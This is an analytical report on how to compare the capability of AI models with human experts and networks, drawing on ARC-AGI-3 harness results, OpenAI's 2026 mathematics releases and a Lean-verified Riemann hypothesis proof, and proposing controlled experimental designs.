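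Reported achievements differ widely in how many agents produced them. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost every result in its October release, which is close to N = 1. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the Navier–Stokes run took about 88 hours, plus 17 hours of formalisation and checking. If ten thousand agents worked for all 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person, which makes the run more comparable to a research community than to a single researcher.

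It is hard to say where even one instance of a model ends, because its memory depends on the software around it. The ARC Prize foundation's ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. In the official test, the software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, and the model scored 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of dropping it.

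OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions a tripling in its title, but the two scores show a nearly fivefold rise, so they may come from different sets of games. One game still shows a clear improvement. No frontier model had got past its first level in the official test, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

Chollet responded by accepting general settings that every customer can use and rejecting software built for the benchmark. This rule also suits comparisons with people, since human players are allowed to remember their plans between moves.

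### What both sides have inherited

A person learns from teachers and books, and a model learns from a large part of what people have written, so both take any test using knowledge from the human network. If the model does better, it may reason better, or it may only have learned more from that network. The same problem affected the comparison of apes with toddlers, because the toddlers had already spent two and a half years among talking adults.

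A recent proof in number theory shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. The points where the zeta function equals zero, called its zeros, determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the relevant zeros have a real part of 1/2. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros with a real part above 7/8.

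In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Alexander Dunn describes the AI's proof as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Mathematicians had expected such a proof to need new concepts. Some of the techniques came from Dunn and his colleague Maksym Radziwiłł.

A model that has read most of mathematics might find a connection that every specialist had missed because it has many more ideas to connect than any of them, rather than because it reasons exceptionally well. An equally good reasoner with a narrower education might have failed.

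How much the machine's breadth of reading matters depends on what we want to know. This report defines capability as performance with a stated body of knowledge. If the person and the machine may each use everything they have learned, the machine's breadth of reading is part of its capability, and an employer who wants a problem solved has no reason to discount it. If we want to know which could do more with the same knowledge, we have to equalise what they know. On the view that large models are cultural technologies, a machine could win the first comparison just by applying other people's work to the problem.

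### One instance against one expert

In the most direct test, one machine instance and one human expert get the same problems, library, software and time, and judges score the answers without knowing who wrote them. If the machine won, it would be the more capable node for that kind of problem under those conditions.

Those conditions can reverse the result. Suppose a model solves 40% of the problems in an hour and 45% in a week, while an expert solves 10% in an hour and 60% in a week. The model does better if the test lasts an hour, but the expert does better if it lasts a week. It is also reasonable to compare them on equal budgets. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's October results cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. At $100 an hour, that would buy one to ten hours of an expert's time.

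For the October results, we know roughly how long the machine worked on each problem, but not how often a specialist with the same library and one free afternoon would have solved it. That rate would probably be very low, since these were open problems, but the difference between a low rate and zero matters when estimating how many specialists would match one machine.

Such a test also needs many problems. If the machine's true success rate is 60% and the expert's is 50%, each would have to attempt about 390 problems to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test needs many experts too, because one expert may be unusually good or bad.

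Even if the machine won, it might have seen similar problems in training, or its advantage might be narrow. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest mathematics problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. As in tests of collective intelligence, the choice of tasks can decide the result, so a general claim that a machine is more intelligent needs a list of task types that researchers fix before the test.

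### Games without instructions

Unfamiliar tasks reduce the advantage of having read a lot. In ARC-AGI-3, a player sees an abstract game and has to discover what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. Ten people who have never seen the game play it, and the second-best of them sets the standard. If that person needs h actions to finish a level and the machine needs a, the machine's score for the level is

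(h/a)², or 1 if the machine needs fewer actions.

A machine that needs ten times as many actions as a person scores only 1%. Later levels count for more of the total score. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, every frontier model it tested scored below 1%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra was doing far better by September. ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness carried forward only the notes the model selected. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's reasoning between moves and condensed long histories.

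| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, the best score was 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000. When the model could keep its reasoning, the best score was 99.9%, at about $19,000. More reasoning effort helped a lot with the Standard harness but made almost no difference when the model could keep its reasoning, so limited memory was probably the main cause of the lower scores.

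A machine would score about 63% if it finished every level with 26% more actions than the human standard, or if it matched the standard on 63% of equally weighted levels and failed the rest. Astra's score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that it failed 37% of the games.

The 99.9% score is strong evidence that one instance with a working memory can at least match a good first-time player at this kind of task. Each level's score is capped at 1, so the result can't show how much better the machine is than that player. ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, but the median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten.

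The scoring favours the machine in one way, because it counts actions but not thinking. A player who works out 50 possible moves before making one gets the same score as a player who sees the right move at once. The result might be different if people and machines had the same time limit or the same budget.

Practice is another possible explanation. Developers have known the format since March and could have trained later models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports evidence of this for Claude Opus 5, an earlier record holder. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

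That is what we would expect if the model had practised a genre, although Ning's test can't identify what Anthropic trained it on. Astra also came out after the format was public, so practice could also explain its score. Most human players have had practice too, from years of playing other games. A better test would use a genre that nobody outside the research team had seen beforehand.

### Learning from the same experience

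A high score shows what a machine can do, but someone who starts with less and learns faster may soon overtake it. To measure learning, researchers could invent a language or a branch of algebra, test everyone, provide the same lessons, and test them again. Suppose these were the results:

| | First test | After the same lessons | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 60% | 70% | 25% |
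| Person | 20% | 60% | 50% |

The machine does better on both tests, but the person has learned more from the lessons. The last column adjusts for the machine having less left to learn, although the final few errors may also be the hardest to remove.

"The same experience" can mean the same number of examples or the same number of hours. A machine could read a textbook hundreds of times in the hours a person needs to read it once, so it might learn more per hour but less from each page it reads. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to measuring learning per example, because each action gives the player one new observation. Astra learns the games in about as many actions as a good human player.

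However, it had far more experience before the game started. Hinton estimated that chatbots learn thousands of times more than any one person. Researchers could make the comparison more equal by training a model from scratch on no more language than a person encounters in twenty years. If the model then matched an educated adult, that would be very good evidence that it learns at least as well as a brain. If it didn't, the comparison might still be unfair to the model, because evolution has shaped the brain for learning, while a new network starts with random weights.

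Researchers should also repeat the test a month later. The person will have forgotten some of the lessons by then. An instance of the model will have lost all of them if its working context is gone, unless somebody saved its notes or trained the model on what it had learned. A machine that learns faster than a person within a day can therefore still learn more slowly over a career.

### Later discoveries from earlier texts

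Another way to control for inherited knowledge is to train a model only on texts written before a chosen date. For example, researchers could train a model on texts up to 1911 and ask it for a theory of gravity like the one Einstein completed in 1915. If it succeeded, it could not have copied the answer.

The texts would need careful checking, because a later edition of an old book may have a modern introduction, and a single misdated textbook could contain the discovery. The question can also reveal part of the answer. Someone who asks a model to connect gravity with the geometry of space has already supplied an idea that took Einstein years to reach. A safer method would be to ask for many predictions, mixing later discoveries with ideas that scientists of the time took seriously but later rejected. A model merely biased towards bold ideas would then make many false predictions.

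Failure would also be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train models today, so the model might be worse at everything. Einstein is also a very high standard, because we chose him after seeing who succeeded. If ability followed a normal distribution, the best of 10,000 physicists would typically be almost four standard deviations above the average. A model could fall well short of that and still be better than most physicists.

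People alive today can't take the same test because they learned about the later discoveries at school, so the model has to be compared with people of the time. They had read the same texts but could also do experiments and talk to each other. If the model matched them using the texts alone, that would suggest its success came more from its own capability than from the network's, although the network still produced the texts.

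### Problems that everyone had failed to solve

Open problems work like a test with today as the cut-off date, provided they really are open. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found existing solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, had marked them open because he didn't know of a solution.

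The results that OpenAI released a year later are much harder to explain as literature searches. An unreleased model had attempted thousands of problems across mathematics and theoretical computer science. Leech and colleagues give these figures, most of them based on OpenAI's own claims:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | about 4,000 |
| Problems with published results | 372 |
| Of these, fully solved according to OpenAI | 63%, or about 234 |
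| Special cases solved | 27%, or about 100 |
| With a complete proof in Lean | 42%, or about 156 |
| Papers withdrawn within days | 3 of 722 |
| Other papers repaired | 14 |

Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives a lower figure, about a third, for the share of results with formal proofs. The average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which rules out a swarm of ten thousand agents.

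About 9% of the problems led to a published result. The model's actual success rate may be higher, because OpenAI published only what it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The rate may also be lower, because many of the results lack an independent check.

A fixed list of problems, with every result published, would give a clearer success rate, but the list would have to be long. If a model with a fixed budget solved two of 50 open problems, its true success rate could be anywhere between about 0.5% and 14%. The low score also wouldn't show that a person would have done better, since mathematicians had left all 50 unsolved.

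Open problems favour the machine for the same reason. People have already failed to solve them, and nobody has made a similar list of the machine's failures for people to attempt. Suppose mathematicians as a whole can solve 50 of 100 problems and a weaker machine can solve 20, with no tendency to solve the same ones. The machine would then solve about 10 of the 50 problems that the mathematicians could not, while they would solve about 40 of the 80 that it could not. A machine could therefore have ten famous successes and still be much less capable overall than the people it is compared with.

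In this example, though, the comparison is with the whole research community. It would be extraordinary for one person to solve a single problem in three hours after many specialists had failed. If most of the October results hold up, a single instance is very probably better than a single mathematician at finding proofs quickly across many fields. It is unclear how much of that advantage comes from its wider reading.

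### Are the proofs right?

A formal proof answers most doubts about correctness, but only if it proves the right statement. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard:

- Does the formal statement mean the same as the original problem?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the statement it claims to prove?
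- Does it exploit a bug in Lean itself?

In mid-November, Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run these tests on many of the October results. The quasi-Riemann proof is one of the better supported results. Leech and colleagues report that somebody outside OpenAI repeated the Lean check, and that the formal statement is only nine lines long, which leaves little room for error. kwnorton reports in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* that Dunn told Georgia Tech he believed a second manuscript, with a weaker limit of 11/12, was correct. But OpenAI says its standard procedure did not produce the quasi-Riemann proof, so the most impressive result of the release probably took much more than three hours.

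A valid formal proof may not support the written proof it accompanies. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution doesn't match the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

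Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies this. Whoever is right, a test on open problems has to rule out the machine's use of unpublished work as well as published solutions.

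In November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper that people can read. Sutherland found that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several independently written checkers had accepted the proof, so an error now seems very unlikely.

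This case also avoids one kind of selection bias. When a company tries thousands of problems and announces the successes, those may be the problems that were easiest for a machine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's point that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Solving it is therefore better evidence than solving a problem chosen afterwards. But it can't establish what a machine can do on its own, because Alpöge guided Claude throughout months of work.

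### What a new member adds to the same team

In NDTV's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims AI Helped Solve 167-Year-Old Math Puzzle*, Alpöge says that he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude then went beyond his expertise. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a newspaper report in which the mathematician Steven Strogatz compares them to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse." We can't divide the credit for the finished proof between them, just as we can't divide the credit for a wall between Lewontin's men who mix the mortar and lay the bricks.

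We could ask instead what each would add to the same team. If a team of mathematicians scores V without help, the contribution of a new member x is

V(team with x) − V(team).

Suppose a team can solve 60 of 100 problems. A new person can solve 50, but the team could already solve 40 of those. A machine can solve 45, but the team could already solve 20 of those. The person is more capable alone, but adds only 10 solutions to the team's total. The machine adds 25 because its abilities overlap less with the team's.

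In a team of copies of that machine, the result would probably reverse. One more copy would add almost nothing, while the person would bring many solutions that the copies lacked. A machine's contribution to one team therefore doesn't measure its intelligence, although it may be what an employer wants to know.

Nobody can rerun the Riemann project with different members, so we don't know how Claude would have done without Alpöge, with a different number theorist, or with an amateur, or how Alpöge would have done with an equally able human colleague. Alessandro Masullo's attempt is only a rough substitute for these comparisons. He had worked on the hypothesis without AI for almost 12 years when a friend of the project released his 940-page draft. His former supervisor thought the draft was credible and had no major gaps, but other readers soon used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo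 took a completely different approach, so we can't treat the difference in outcome as the effect of adding Claude.

### Crossing the type of node with the network

We can learn more by testing people and machines both alone and in a network, on the same tasks. The basic experiment has four conditions:

| | Isolated | Connected |
|---|---|---|
| Person | One person works alone (P₀) | One person joins a panel of four (P₁) |
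| Machine | One instance works alone (M₀) | One instance joins a panel of four (M₁) |

The symbols stand for the average score in each condition. Every panel contains two people and two instances, so each newcomer meets both. Everyone has the same eight hours, offline library and software. Researchers assign tasks and people to conditions at random, and judges don't know which condition an answer came from. Panel members communicate by text, with a short delay on all messages, so they can't easily tell whether the newcomer is a person or a machine.

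M₀ − P₀ is the machine's advantage alone, and M₁ − P₁ is its advantage in a network. P₁ − P₀ and M₁ − M₀ show how much better a panel does than a lone member of each type. The *interaction* is the difference between those last two gains:

(M₁ − M₀) − (P₁ − P₀).

The researchers would have to decide beforehand how to interpret the results. Suppose they agree that a difference of ten percentage points is large enough to matter. These made-up scores show the main possibilities.

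| What the result favours | P₀ | P₁ | M₀ | M₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 30% | 35% | 60% | 65% |
| The network | 30% | 60% | 32% | 62% |
| Both | 30% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Neither by itself | 30% | 35% | 30% | 60% |
| Neither at all | 30% | 33% | 31% | 34% |

The result supports the capability explanation if the machine leads by at least ten points in both settings and joining a panel adds less than ten points to the score of each type. It supports the network explanation if joining a panel adds at least ten points for both types and the machine's lead is small in both settings. In the fourth row, the machine working alone does no better than a person working alone but uses the panel's help far better, so the gain depends on the combination of capability and network. If all scores are close to zero or 100%, the tasks were too hard or too easy, and the result supports neither explanation.

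Two additional conditions would help explain a network effect. Panels of four without a newcomer would show what the fifth member contributes. Groups of five who work separately, with a fixed rule for combining their answers, would show how much of the benefit comes from group size and how much from communication.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. If scores within each condition have a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers need about 63 results per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two conditions. Detecting a ten-point interaction takes about 126 per condition, because it combines the random errors of all four conditions. Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with models from several developers, because repeated runs of one model represent only that model, whereas a random sample of people represents a population.

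An isolated node can't consult other people or machines, but it keeps what it has already learned from them. The researchers should therefore run the experiment twice, once with ordinary research problems and once with an invented subject that everyone learns from the same short textbook. If the machine outperforms the person on the ordinary problems but not on the invented subject, its advantage probably comes from inherited knowledge. If its lead is just as large on both, that explanation becomes much weaker.

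Existing results cover only parts of this design, and they come from different tasks. ARC-AGI-3 compares isolated people with isolated machines. OpenAI's October results mostly come from isolated machines, without people working under the same conditions, and the Riemann proof came from a person and a machine working together. We can't measure the effect of the network by comparing a puzzle-game score with a proof in number theory, because they have no common scale.

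Researchers could also use the design to estimate how many extra people one machine is worth, by testing connected groups of two, four, eight and sixteen people. If one isolated machine scored as well as a group of eight, it would be worth seven extra people on those tasks, with that time limit and that way of working together. If the largest group fell short, the experiment would only show that the machine was worth more than 15 extra people. If groups did worse as they grew, they might never match the machine, and better organisation could then help more than additional members.
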